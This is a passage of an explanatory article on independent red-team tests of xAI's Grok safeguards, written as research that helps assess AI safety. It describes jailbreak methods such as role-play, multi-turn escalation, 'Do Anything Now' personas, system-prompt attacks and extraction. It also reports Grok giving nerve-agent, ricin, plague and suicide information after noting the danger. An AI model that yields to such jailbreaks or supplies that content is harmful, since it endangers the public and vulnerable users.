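# Independent Red-Team Tests of the Safeguards on Grok Models

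## How Grok's safeguards are built and how outsiders test them

Grok is a family of large language models, programs that write answers to what users type. It is made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded. People use Grok as a chatbot on the web, in a phone app and inside the social network X, and businesses build it into their own software. The models' safeguards include training to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon, and further barriers that xAI puts around the models. Since Grok 3 came out in February 2025, outsiders including individual researchers, security firms, academics and government reviewers have tried to get past these safeguards. This work is usually called red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker would.

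xAI marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals: it offered a "spicy" mode, which SpaceX later listed as a risk when it sold shares to the public, as Edser reported in *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, and Musk pitched a 2026 model as "maximally truth-seeking" next to its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to a company notice that Longterm Wiki preserves, and by July the business was releasing models under the name SpaceXAI.

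### The layers

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out a "basic refusal policy" under which the company's public models decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, gives examples including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking, with extra weight on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI bases the policy on intent because a model sees too little context to tell malice from curiosity. This is reasonable, but it only makes requests easy to refuse when the user announces a criminal purpose. Someone who asks for the same information as a novelist or a safety inspector has shown no clear intent, and much of what attackers do is hide theirs.

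Refusal training builds the policy into the model itself. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company trained Grok 4.1 on demonstrations of good responses to both benign and harmful queries. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a process with more steps. xAI first fine-tuned the model on examples of written-out reasoning about the refusal policy, so that it would work through the policy before answering. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, on a mixture of harmful and harmless queries. The harmless queries matter because a model trained only to refuse would also reject legitimate requests, such as a chemistry student's questions. xAI also used the model to generate adversarial versions of requests for the training data. The trained model has a strong tendency to follow the policy, but it contains nothing that works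 like a list of banned topics, and unfamiliar wording can fall outside what the training covered.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. For Grok 4, xAI put the refusal policy there, along with a warning about attempts to get around it, and credited this text with much of the model's caution. xAI can change the system prompt without retraining the model, but these instructions only take effect if someone supplies them.

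An input filter is a separate classifier that blocks certain requests before Grok answers them. Grok 4 had filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, both in the consumer product and on the route for businesses. xAI kept the weapons filters narrow, aiming them at substantial help with the critical steps of making a weapon rather than biology or chemistry in general. It built no filter for hacking because it judged the refusal policy sufficient. A year later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) described new safeguards specific to cyberattacks, but it said the filters were present on "some deployment surfaces", so testers can no longer assume that a given route has them.

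Monitoring, the last layer, means watching how people use the model, during a conversation or afterwards, so that the company can step in or fix a weakness. The company has published less about this layer than about any other. In April 2026, xAI still only planned to explore real-time safety monitoring. By August, SpaceXAI was treating the attacks that still succeeded as cases for continued monitoring and patching. Outsiders can hardly test monitoring, because they can record whether the model gave a harmful answer but rarely learn whether anyone at the company noticed.

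### One request, two routes

In Grok 4 as xAI described it in August 2025, an input filter checks a consumer app user's request for chemical weapon instructions. The filter covers chemical weapons, so it should block a plainly worded request, and the user then gets no answer from Grok. If the user rewords the request and the filter lets it through, the model receives xAI's system prompt, which includes the refusal policy, followed by the request. Both the system prompt and the model's training push towards a refusal. If Grok answers anyway, the text goes to the user, and monitoring is the only remaining layer that xAI describes.

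According to xAI, the filter also covers messages sent through the API, the programming interface that lets businesses and researchers reach a model without the consumer app. But API customers largely control the system prompt, which users of the web version cannot set. A bank that builds a help desk on Grok may write a strict one, a researcher may leave it empty, and an attacker may fill it with instructions to comply, an attack that xAI includes in its own tests as a "system jailbreak". If the system prompt is empty and xAI adds no instructions of its own, refusal training is the only safeguard besides the filter.

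Fraud is on the list of things Grok should refuse, but xAI does not name it among the classes its filters cover. A request for help with a fraud scheme may therefore face only one safeguard if it is sent through the API with no system prompt, while the same request in the app faces at least two. A report that Grok answered a request is missing important information if it doesn't say whether the tester used the app or the API.

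Safeguards can also vary among API customers, because companies can reach Grok through another firm's cloud, and that firm may add its own layers. The terms in Microsoft's *Grok-4.20 Reasoning*, a catalogue page for its Azure service, require customers to use both a system safety message and Microsoft's own content filter. SpaceXAI also distributes Grok 4.6 through several "model gateways", intermediaries such as OpenRouter that pass requests to many different models.

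### The models

The tests span almost two years, and Grok changed several times in that period.

- **Grok 3**, February 2025.
- **Grok 4**, 9 July 2025. Musk presented it in a livestream that Axios covered in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). It came out without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, so the first testers had no official account of its safeguards. The model card bears the date 20 August.
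- **Grok 4.1**, November 2025.
- **Grok 4.20**, with a card of 7 April 2026. xAI also writes the name as 4.2. The model can run as a single agent or as several working together.
- **Grok 4.3**, 2026. It was out before Grok 4.5, since the company used it to generate training data for that model, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).
- **Grok 4.5**, 8 July 2026, which the company pitched mainly as a tool for coding and office work.
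- **Grok 4.6**, 12 August 2026, a further-trained version of Grok 4.5.
- **Grok 4.7**, 21 September 2026. It has a new base model and new safeguards, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

Grok 4.7 was still the newest full release in early December 2026. Several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing and Grok 5 had not come out, according to the Chinese news report *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (凤凰网, 2026).

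The version number alone does not identify the product tested. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 through the API and in coding tools, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* deferred release in the consumer apps to "a later date". Grok 4.6 came out the same way. Anyone who tested either model in its first days was therefore testing a product for developers, not the consumer chatbot.

### How an attack works

The simplest test is to ask plainly for something forbidden. If the model answers, the safeguards have failed even though the tester made no attempt to get around them. If it refuses, the tester can try a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or staging a request so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse.

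GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short briefing by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the main types of attack. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to adopt a character to whom the usual limits do not apply. Developers have trained their systems against the best-known versions, but role-play can still succeed, particularly in combination with other techniques. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the request over several messages, each of which can look harmless. A well-known version, Crescendo, starts with an innocent topic and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. A filter that examines each message alone has little to detect, and the model may be more likely to comply because it has already been helpful in the conversation. Automated attacks use other AI systems. One rewrites the request, another judges the result, and they repeat the process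 until an attempt succeeds.

The same weakness underlies all of these: according to GAO, generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones, and no current system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. One successful jailbreak of Grok is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to Grok. The amount of effort the attack took and the results of the same attack on rival models are more informative.

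Some tests evaluate Grok as an agent, meaning a model with access to tools such as e-mail or a web browser. An agent can fail in two ways. It may carry out a fraud at its user's request, or it may harm its user by following hostile instructions that someone else has hidden in a web page or document it reads, which is called prompt injection. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so a single "safety" score that combines them is hard to interpret.

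### What changes a score

Most systematic tests report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If a tester tries ten wordings of each of 50 harmful requests, and exactly one wording of each works, the tester could report a rate of 10%, because 50 of the 500 wordings succeeded, or just as honestly 100%, because all 50 requests were answered.

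The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5%, a single attempt will usually fail, but twenty attempts succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the risk if a model refuses a request however often it is repeated, or understate it if a human attacker learns from each refusal. Still, a company that tries each request once and an attacker who tries many times can get very different success rates from the same model.

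xAI's own headline measure is the answer rate: the share of requests that Grok should refuse but answers. (The company calls it the "violation rate" in the Grok 4.20 card and "compliance" in the card for Grok 4.6.) It can be taken with or without jailbreaks, so it is not always a measure of attack. For Grok 4, xAI used thousands of queries in six languages, all written to show clear criminal intent. That is a fair test of the company's stated policy. It is a less good guide to what happens when the intent is hidden, and SpaceXAI later widened the set to include queries whose purpose ranges "from overt to well-hidden". The company's main chat tests also used single messages up to Grok 4.20, whereas the Grok 4.6 card includes multi-turn attacks.

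Outside testers choose their own requests, and their choice can raise or lower the score. A model with good refusal training can easily handle openly criminal requests. Borderline questions are harder to handle and to score. If Grok answers a question about a dangerous chemical from someone who has shown no ill intent, a tester may count a failure where xAI would say that the model followed its policy. Such a result may be a good reason to criticise the policy, but it does not show that the safeguards failed.

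Testers must then decide which answers count as harmful. With thousands of responses to read, they often have another model do the grading. xAI also does this, using a separate model to grade whether Grok assisted or refused. This is quick and consistent, but a willing answer is not always a useful one. Grok might agree to a dangerous request and then give vague or wrong instructions. A grader that looks only for refusals would count this as a successful attack, while a chemist who read the answer might not. A test can also require more than a refusal. In SpaceXAI's self-harm test, a model that refuses but does not direct the user to help also fails.

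Test results also depend on whether the safeguards were switched on. Developers remove them to measure what a model knows, and SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted configuration of Grok 4.6 to test its hacking ability. A high score on that test is evidence of capability, but it does not measure how often the public product refuses. A low attack success rate is also not enough to make a model good, since a model that refused every message would score zero. Careful testers therefore include harmless requests and count how many the model refuses.

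## Reports from individual testers who asked Grok for dangerous instructions

The earliest outside evidence about Grok's safeguards came from individuals who typed dangerous requests into a new model and posted the results online. Three such reports, on Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, drew wide attention. None of the testers published a success rate, so the reports are more like case studies than measurements.

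### Grok 3: chemical weapons and supplier lists

Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur who calls himself an "AI evangelist", posted his results on X in February 2025, the week after Grok 3 came out. He had used DeepSearch, a Grok tool that searches the web and compiles what it finds into a report. He said Grok gave him hundreds of pages of instructions for chemical weapons, with a full list of suppliers and advice on getting the materials (Daily Dot, 2025). He also asked for plans to assassinate Musk and received several. In a video, he said that he and about nine other people had been trying to reach xAI to get it to take some of this down or temporarily switch the model off.

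Other users posted similar results that week. One shared a conversation that began with how to make and sell drugs without being caught and ended with a chemical weapon that Grok had invented and named. Others obtained instructions for petrol bombs and 3D-printed guns. Because so many accounts reported the same behaviour, Ekenstam is unlikely to have faked his screenshots or hit a rare glitch. xAI later acknowledged in the Grok 4 model card that earlier generations had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity".

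DeepSearch draws on public web pages, so much of Ekenstam's material was probably already public. That makes the result less alarming, but not harmless. xAI's safety framework lists automated "knowledge compilation" among the ways a model without safeguards could speed up weapons development. For example, each supplier on a list may have a public website, but without the list, someone planning an attack would have to work out what to buy and who sells it.

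In the same week, users found that Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee for the change. VentureBeat contrasted this instruction with the model's permissiveness about weapons. Ekenstam soon noticed that xAI had added safeguards against his original requests, though he could still get around some of them.

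### Grok 4: recognising harm and answering anyway

A tester using the name Eleventh Hour tried Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July 2025, just after its release, and described the results on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The tester avoided role-play, gradual escalation and other established jailbreak techniques. At most, the tester made a weak claim of educational purpose and asked Grok to disregard other instructions. Grok complied on every topic in the post: two nerve agents, fentanyl, growing plague bacteria, nuclear weapons, extremist propaganda in Arabic and suicide.

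Eleventh Hour's insistence that this was not a jailbreak, because there were no safeguards to break, is slightly too strong. A false claim of educational purpose is still a pretext, and the suicide request was indirect enough that Grok had to infer what the user wanted. But these are about the weakest pretexts a tester could use, and any serious safeguard should withstand them.

The answers also differed in how much harm they could do. Eleventh Hour thought the nuclear weapons answer had little practical use because ordinary people cannot get weapons-grade plutonium. The propaganda called for mass killing and named cities as targets, and unlike a weapon recipe, it could be used as written. The tester did not try advanced biological weapons, malicious code or anything involving children, but concluded that nothing would reasonably stop Grok 4 from helping with advanced biological weapons.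 This was a guess, though the plague answer made the concern reasonable.

Grok 4 reasons before it answers and shows the user a summary of its reasoning. In several tests, Grok described the request as dangerous or illegal in this summary, then researched the topic and answered in full. One answer about a nerve agent was several pages long. In the plague test, however, the visible reasoning was unrelated to the request and covered a search on X for xAI's announcements.

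Eleventh Hour said that the model knows what it is being asked to do and does not seem to care. A language model learns from ordinary text that nerve agents kill people and that making them is a crime. It can still help someone make them, because refusing is a separate behaviour that the developer has to train into the model or ask for in its instructions.

xAI's own results fit this explanation. When xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt, Grok 4 reasoned about the policy explicitly and refused far more harmful requests. Had the model been unable to recognise harmful requests, an instruction to refuse them would have achieved little. What Grok 4 lacked in July was probably a strong enough link between recognising harm and refusing.

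However, users of Grok 4 cannot see its actual reasoning, as the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out at the time. The summaries may leave things out, and even the full text might not reveal what determined the answer. In the tests, the system described the danger before it complied, but this does not establish that the model weighed the danger and dismissed it.

Reporters at LBC, a British radio station, found a different form of the same gap. While Grok was working on a request about suicide, its visible reasoning included "Suicide isn't explicitly listed as a disallowed activity", followed by the thought that giving details might amount to assisting self-harm. It then gave highly specific information, Henrys reports in *Grok gives out detailed information on suicide methods and techniques*. The model seems to have checked the request against a list of prohibited activities and treated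 a missing entry as a reason to go ahead. If so, a written policy that helps a reasoning model refuse requests involving the harms it names can also lead the model to comply when a harm is omitted.

LBC had used a jailbreak rather than a plain request. Grok did not give step-by-step instructions for certain methods, and it ended its answers with sources of help. It first refused to write a suicide note but wrote one after the reporters reframed the request. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot refused the same prompts and directed the reporters to helplines.

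An independent test in August 2025 supported Eleventh Hour's findings on chemical weapons. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for detailed nerve agent production procedures after xAI had published a model card saying that the model answered almost no harmful queries. Within about a week, Grok 4 had stopped complying. Certain words now triggered a filter, and the model itself sometimes refused. The blogger suspected that xAI's test queries were unrealistic, perhaps because they all stated a wish to do harm. xAI did write its queries to show clear criminal intent, which plausibly explains why the model refused them. It does not explain why the chemical weapons filter let the blogger's request through.

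### Grok 4.5: a jailbreak within hours

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for attacking new models on release, reported breaking Grok 4.5 in July 2026, a year after the Grok 4 tests. Huxiu's *Grok 4.5发布后遭安全质疑* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the jailbreak came within hours of the release and describes the output as high-risk prohibited content. This time the attack combined fiction with long inputs, which can weaken a model's attention to its safety rules. It followed an approach that had already worked against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

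Pliny adapted an earlier attack rather than inventing a new one, so "within hours" leaves out whatever work went into breaking Fable 5. The report is also not evidence that Grok 4.5 was weaker than Claude, since the same approach had worked on both.

In its own tests of the same model, SpaceXAI found that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. The tests used a broad set of jailbreaks, including recent techniques, attacks over several messages and attacks through the system prompt. This result is compatible with Pliny's. If every attempt had an independent 0.73% chance of success, about 95 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success, and a program can make that many quickly. An expert can also succeed much more often than the average attack in a company's test set would, by starting with an attack that has worked elsewhere.

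The average result across attacks matters even less once an attacker finds one that can be reused. As the AI Lab Watch post argued about Grok 4, a system can withstand most attacks and still fail whenever a user chooses the one that works. Pliny's report shows that a search for such an attack could succeed quickly against Grok 4.5, but it does not establish how many different requests the jailbreak worked on, or for how long.

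### What a handful of successes can show

One well-documented success is enough to refute a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer. It can also show that such an answer can be obtained with no more effort than the tester used. Eleventh Hour's tests showed that a paying user could obtain chemical weapon instructions from Grok 4 in July 2025 without an elaborate technique, and that finding would hold however often other attempts failed.

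Individual reports are a weak basis for estimating how often Grok complies, because people post the requests that worked and readers seldom learn how many did not. Eleventh Hour might have made exactly seven requests, one for each of the two nerve agents and the five other topics, and Grok might have answered them all. Even if those seven had been a random sample of harmful requests, a model with a true compliance rate of only 65% would answer all seven about one time in twenty. The sample was not random, because the tester chose the topics and the wording.

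Comparisons with rivals can also mislead. LBC's reporters tried the same prompts on other chatbots, which is better than making no comparison, but they had found a framing that worked on Grok. ChatGPT might have failed against a framing developed for ChatGPT. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times article, that the geneticist Kevin Esvelt shared conversations in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had all given him hazardous biological information. Someone who read only about those conversations could conclude that these three models were the unsafe ones.

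### Whether the instructions were any good

None of the three reports established that Grok's instructions would have worked. Eleventh Hour claimed no interest in the contents of the dangerous answers, and the post includes no chemist's assessment of them. The weapon Grok made up in February 2025 shows why this is hard to establish. A language model can write a fluent recipe for something that does not exist, and it will look much like a real one to most readers.

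In another LBC test, in January 2026, reporters obtained instructions from Grok for ricin, chlorine gas and nitrogen mustard gas, along with information about turning anthrax into a weapon. Grok at first identified certain details as restricted and tried to change the subject, but the whole process took less than five minutes, according to Henrys in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*. LBC then consulted specialists, making this test the closest thing to an expert check.

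They confirmed that the guidance on ricin could cause serious harm, including accidental poisoning of the person following it. That risk is as great with inaccurate instructions as with accurate ones. LBC did not report that anyone had checked the individual steps against known methods or compared the answers with what a search engine would find.

The specialists disagreed about how much Grok adds to the risk. Lennie Phillips, who investigated the Syrian government's chemical weapons and now works at the defence think tank RUSI, was the most worried. RUSI's *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* reproduces his view that the information "widens the pool of potential users", because it shows people that they need less specialised equipment than they thought and makes them less likely to be caught. James Milnes, a former chemical and biological weapons specialist at NATO and the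 British defence ministry, thought that most of the knowledge had been available for years and that the main obstacles were still intent, materials and practical skill. Alexander Ghionis, a researcher at the University of Sussex, warned that a fluent answer can make a weapon seem much more feasible than it is.

These positions overlap. Milnes accepted that AI speeds up learning, and Phillips did not claim that a chatbot can replace laboratory skill. It remains unresolved whether a lack of practical skill would still stop most of the people whom Grok encourages to try. The fact that the chemistry is already public is a weaker answer to Phillips' point about avoiding detection, because advice on what gives people away helps even someone who already has the recipe.

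Knowledge tests give indirect evidence that Grok can be accurate. xAI reported that the API version of Grok 4 answered 60% of the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on solving problems in virology lab work, compared with 22.1% for human experts. The company also published a summary of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but deleted it within two days. According to the passage preserved in the AI Lab Watch post, Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, much as other leading models did. These results make it harder to dismiss Grok's answers as nonsense, but neither test examined the answers that the individual testers received. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* notes that after Esvelt's conversations became public, AI companies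 maintained that their tools do not provide enough information to cause real-world harm.

### The dispute over whether refusals matter

Some readers of Eleventh Hour's post accepted the findings but denied that they were important. One commenter asked people not to confuse existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from humanity, with "brand safety", a company's interest in avoiding embarrassing output. On this view, a system's danger depends mainly on how capable it is. Anyone can get a language model to write hideous things before its developer trains it not to, and that training has almost no effect on whether a future version could overpower humanity. xAI would then deserve criticism for building ever more capable models, but hardly any for what Grok said about nerve agents.

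A commenter also suggested that refusal training might do slight damage. Researchers hope to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and a model that always helps might do this better than one that sometimes declines. The commenter admitted that the effect could also be the reverse, and said it was small either way.

The argument is strong if the worry is an AI that pursues its own aims, because a model's willingness to explain a nerve agent is little evidence of whether it would deceive its developers or resist being shut down. The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. If capability is what makes a model dangerous, as the argument assumes, then a model that really can help make a biological weapon is dangerous in the hands of anyone who can get that help, and refusals and filters determine who can. These safeguards may have mattered little when models could offer little help,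 but they become more important as models improve.

The AI Lab Watch post makes a better argument against alarm, though it is scathing about xAI. It argues that misuse through a company's API is a relatively small problem. Developers only have to avoid adding to what attackers can already get from downloadable, stolen or weakly protected models, and they largely know how to do this. They could also withdraw a model if misuse became serious. But that requires someone to notice the misuse in time, and according to the post, xAI had no apparent plan for detecting misuse and responding to it. The comparison with what attackers can already get is also less reassuring if Grok is the weakly protected model they are using.

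Other commenters replied that Grok's compliance revealed negligence, even if capability matters more. The sceptic answered that a company cannot be negligent for leaving out something useless. xAI cannot use that defence, because its position is that its safeguards are useful. The company reported biology scores well above those of human experts and judged the overall risk to be low "with these mitigations". Its conclusion that the risk is low therefore depends heavily on the safeguards, and is poorly supported if they fail, whatever one thinks of refusals in general.

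Eleventh Hour did the tests in July, before xAI published that argument in August, so the tests could not refute it. The August test by AI Lab Watch is better evidence on this point, since Grok 4 complied with a plain request after the card appeared.

The charge that xAI was negligent in July has to rest on other grounds. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, xAI signed commitments to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025), yet it released Grok 4 without a safety report. A few instructions in the system prompt also turned out to prevent many of the harmful answers. Leaving out such a simple measure is hard to excuse as a considered judgement that refusals do not matter, especially as xAI adopted it soon afterwards.

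SpaceXAI's argument for Grok 4.5 depended less on refusals. The company described the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as solid but below its threshold for concern, and added that help with weapons "remains gated" by refusals. Pliny's jailbreak is relevant only to the claim about refusals.

The sceptical position is weakest on self-harm, because the obstacles that Milnes pointed to, materials and laboratory skill, offer little protection to someone in a suicidal crisis. Eleventh Hour came to regard Grok's answers about self-harm as the most serious finding and argued that even an imperfect refusal makes instructions somewhat harder to get. One commenter, after seeing an example, doubted that such instructions would seriously harm anybody and was glad that the model had answered directly.

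There is some evidence against that view, although it concerns ChatGPT. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the death of a 16-year-old in England who had used a simple pretext to get past the chatbot's safeguards. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the chatbot's failure contributed directly to the death, though a single case can hardly prove this. Still, many people are at risk. Moore's *Over one million people speak to ChatGPT about suicide every week* cites OpenAI figures showing that about 1.2 million people a week discuss taking their own lives with ChatGPT. The number may be much lower for Grok, but its users will include people in the same situation, and an argument about human extinction is no reason to answer them as Grok answered Eleventh Hour.

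## Security companies' tests with fixed sets of jailbreaks

In April 2024, three of the four jailbreaks in Adversa AI's *LLM Red Teaming* worked on the first version of Grok, which tied with Mistral's Le Chat for last place among seven chatbots. Adversa is one of several companies that sell security testing for AI systems and publish some of their results. These companies usually fix a set of attacks in advance, run it on a model and count how many attacks succeed. Readers then know how many attacks the company tried, which the individual testers seldom reported in their posts, and can compare models if the company has run the same attacks on several.

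### Adversa AI on Grok 3

Adversa AI published its test of Grok 3, *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming*, on 18 February 2025, in the week of the model's release. The test covers three kinds of attack. A linguistic jailbreak relies on wording and psychological tricks, such as asking the model to play a character. A programming jailbreak disguises the request as a coding task. An adversarial jailbreak uses text that the model processes in nearly the same way as a forbidden phrase, though it looks nothing like that phrase to a person. Adversa first tried an existing role-play jailbreak, and it worked. The topics included bombs, an illegal psychedelic drug and disposing of a body.

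Adversa wrote that every approach succeeded against Grok 3, but Tangermann, in *Researchers Find Elon Musk's New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking*, reported that three of four techniques worked. Adversa's page shows three techniques, all successful. It has no result for a fourth, although the company's previous test included one, a combination of methods. Adversa may have skipped that attack on Grok 3. "Three of four" would be right only if Adversa tried it, failed and left out the result.

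The comparison with rivals comes from Adversa AI's previous test, *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025), published two weeks earlier. In that test, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood all four attacks, while DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi 1.5 and an experimental Google model, Gemini Flash 2 Thinking, withstood none. Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, told Tangermann that Grok 3's safety was "on par with Chinese LLMs, not Western-grade security". Google's model is an exception to that division, though Google had not yet put it in the public Gemini app.

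Adversa used one attack per category, so a single error changes a model's score by a quarter. Adversa's numbers contain errors. Its text says the programming jailbreak worked on two of the seven models, but its results table lists four.

It is also unclear whether Grok 3 needed a jailbreak. In 2024, Adversa noticed that the first Grok gave bomb-making information on a plain request, so it switched to a topic that the model refused. Adversa did not publish a similar check for the harmful requests it put to Grok 3, and other users were getting weapons instructions from the model that week with little effort. Some of Adversa's successes may therefore show that the model lacked refusals, which would be worse for xAI than having refusals that a jailbreak could bypass.

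Adversa also used a trick to extract Grok 3's full system prompt after a direct request failed. Polyakov considered this a more serious kind of flaw because the text gives attackers a "blueprint" for later exploits. Knowing the instructions does help attackers get around them, but the prompt is not dangerous in itself, and safeguards that work only while their wording is secret are already weak.

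### Holistic AI's 37 jailbreaks

Holistic AI, a London company that sells software for auditing AI models, tested Grok 3 a week after Adversa did. It used 37 jailbreak prompts from its own collection and from published research, including well-known ones such as "Do Anything Now" that try to make a model take on a persona without rules. xAI had not yet opened Grok 3's API, so Holistic AI used the chatbot in "Think" mode, in which the model reasons before answering. Another language model sorted the answers into safe and unsafe, and people checked the results. According to *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025), Grok 3 blocked one of the 37 prompts (2.7%).

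The company tested other models with the same number of jailbreaks, and usually with 200 further prompts. The table combines that audit's results with those in Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library*. The intervals and the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Jailbreaks blocked, of 37 | 95% interval | Unsafe answers to the other 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
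| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 91–100% | 0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 37 | 91–100% | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 36 | 86–100% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 18–50% | 2 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 0.1–14% | not tested |

The intervals show how much chance could have affected each result. If Grok 3's true blocking rate is *p*, the probability that it blocks no more than one of 37 prompts is

(1 − *p*)^37 + 37 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^36

This falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 14%, so a true rate above 14% would very rarely produce a result this bad. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of about 0.1%. The 2.7% figure is therefore imprecise, but the gap between Grok 3 and o1 is far too large to be due to chance. Grok 3 also did worse than DeepSeek R1. The one-prompt difference between GPT-4.5 and the two models above it is not meaningful.

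This calculation assumes that the 37 prompts were drawn independently from all possible jailbreaks, which they were not. If most of them were variations on the unrestricted persona, a model that accepted one would probably accept many others, and the test may have mostly measured a single weakness.

Holistic AI's definition of a failure matters even more. Its *ChatGPT 4.5 Jailbreaking & Red Teaming Analysis* reproduces the one jailbreak that GPT-4.5 failed to block. The prompt told the model to become an unrestricted character but did not ask for anything harmful. GPT-4.5 took the character's name, greeted the user and asked what was on their mind. Holistic AI scored this as unsafe because the model should not have adopted the persona. Grok 3's 36 failures may include equally harmless answers, but Holistic AI did not publish them, so the number is unknown. Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025)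 reported that Grok 3 resisted only 2.7% of attempts, which readers could easily have taken to mean that it gave dangerous instructions in all 36 failures.

The audit also left Grok 3 out of its test of ordinary requests, which used 200 extra prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, on similar topics. According to Lazzaro (2025), in *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, Holistic AI said it could not feasibly run that many prompts on Grok 3 without an API. DeepSeek R1 failed 25 of the 37 jailbreaks but gave only two unsafe answers to the 200 extra prompts, while o1 blocked every jailbreak and gave five unsafe answers. The difference between two and five is too small to rank the models, but R1's results show that a model can be easy to jailbreak and still handle nearly all ordinary prompts safely. Grok 3's very poor jailbreak score therefore does not show how often it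 would have refused a plain request.

"Unsafe" was a broad category. Lazzaro reports that it included subtly biased hiring recommendations and risky investment advice with no disclaimer, which are very different from the weapons instructions that individual testers obtained.

### Old jailbreaks and perfect scores

Public jailbreaks are flawed test material because developers can read them too. According to Adversa, attackers were using role-play within days of the first ChatGPT release, so OpenAI had had more than two years to train its models against it by the time of these tests. Adversa chose a less popular jailbreak related to "Do Anything Now" because developers might have trained their models on the original without fixing the underlying weakness. Its 2024 test gave some support to this concern. The most famous adversarial jailbreak of the time failed on all seven chatbots, but ChatGPT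 returned an error instead of a refusal, which led Adversa to suspect that OpenAI had simply blacklisted it.

The perfect scores of o1 and Claude 3.7 may therefore be partly due to familiarity with the prompts, and either model might have failed a new attack. A test of 37 old jailbreaks is not enough to support Lazzaro's headline, which calls Claude 3.7 the most secure model yet.

Grok 3's result is worse because the prompts were old. Attackers could find these jailbreaks online and copy them without any skill, and xAI could have found them just as easily before the release. Tests with known attacks are quite good at exposing neglected safeguards, although passing them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

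### Holistic AI on Grok 4

In July 2025, Holistic AI tested Grok 4 through the API with three sets of 100 prompts, and people scored every answer. Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reports that 10% of the answers to jailbreaks were safe. Without a jailbreak, 89% of the answers were safe on a "standard" set about topics such as misinformation and bias, and 85% were safe on a set of overtly malicious requests involving hate speech, violence or fraud.

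SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025), based on an interview with Holistic AI's researchers, gives the total as 100 prompts across the three categories. Holistic AI's own figure is more plausible, because dividing 100 prompts equally would give sets of 33 or 34, which could not produce a score of 89%.

The rise in safe answers from 2.7% for Grok 3 to 10% for Grok 4 is not evidence that the safeguards improved. Grok 4 gave ten safe answers in 100, so its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%, which overlaps with Grok 3's. The two tests also used different numbers of prompts and accessed the models in different ways.

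The scores on plain requests are more informative. Holistic AI's larger sample indicates that Grok 4 usually behaved acceptably even when a request was openly malicious. Eleventh Hour got an answer on every topic in the LessWrong post that same month, but chose different topics and added slight pretexts, so both results can be true. Still, a model that gives an unsafe answer to 15 of 100 openly malicious requests, without a jailbreak, has poor safeguards.

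Holistic AI wrote that Grok 4 performed "significantly worse" than leading models on the same tests, but the text of its report gives no figures for those models. It also does not specify whether the testers supplied a system prompt. This is a serious omission in an API test, because SplxAI, another security company, got very different results when it tested Grok 4 with and without one. Holistic AI nevertheless concluded that Grok's "system prompts" were too weak to prevent harm, which cannot be right if the testers left the system prompt empty.

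The company also presented its results as a sign that red-teaming could have prevented Grok's antisemitic posts on X that month. Testing before release is sensible, but sending a set of jailbreaks through the API measures how the model responds when someone tries to trick it. Such a test might not have uncovered a fault in the chatbot on X, which runs under different instructions.

### NeuralTrust's multi-turn attack

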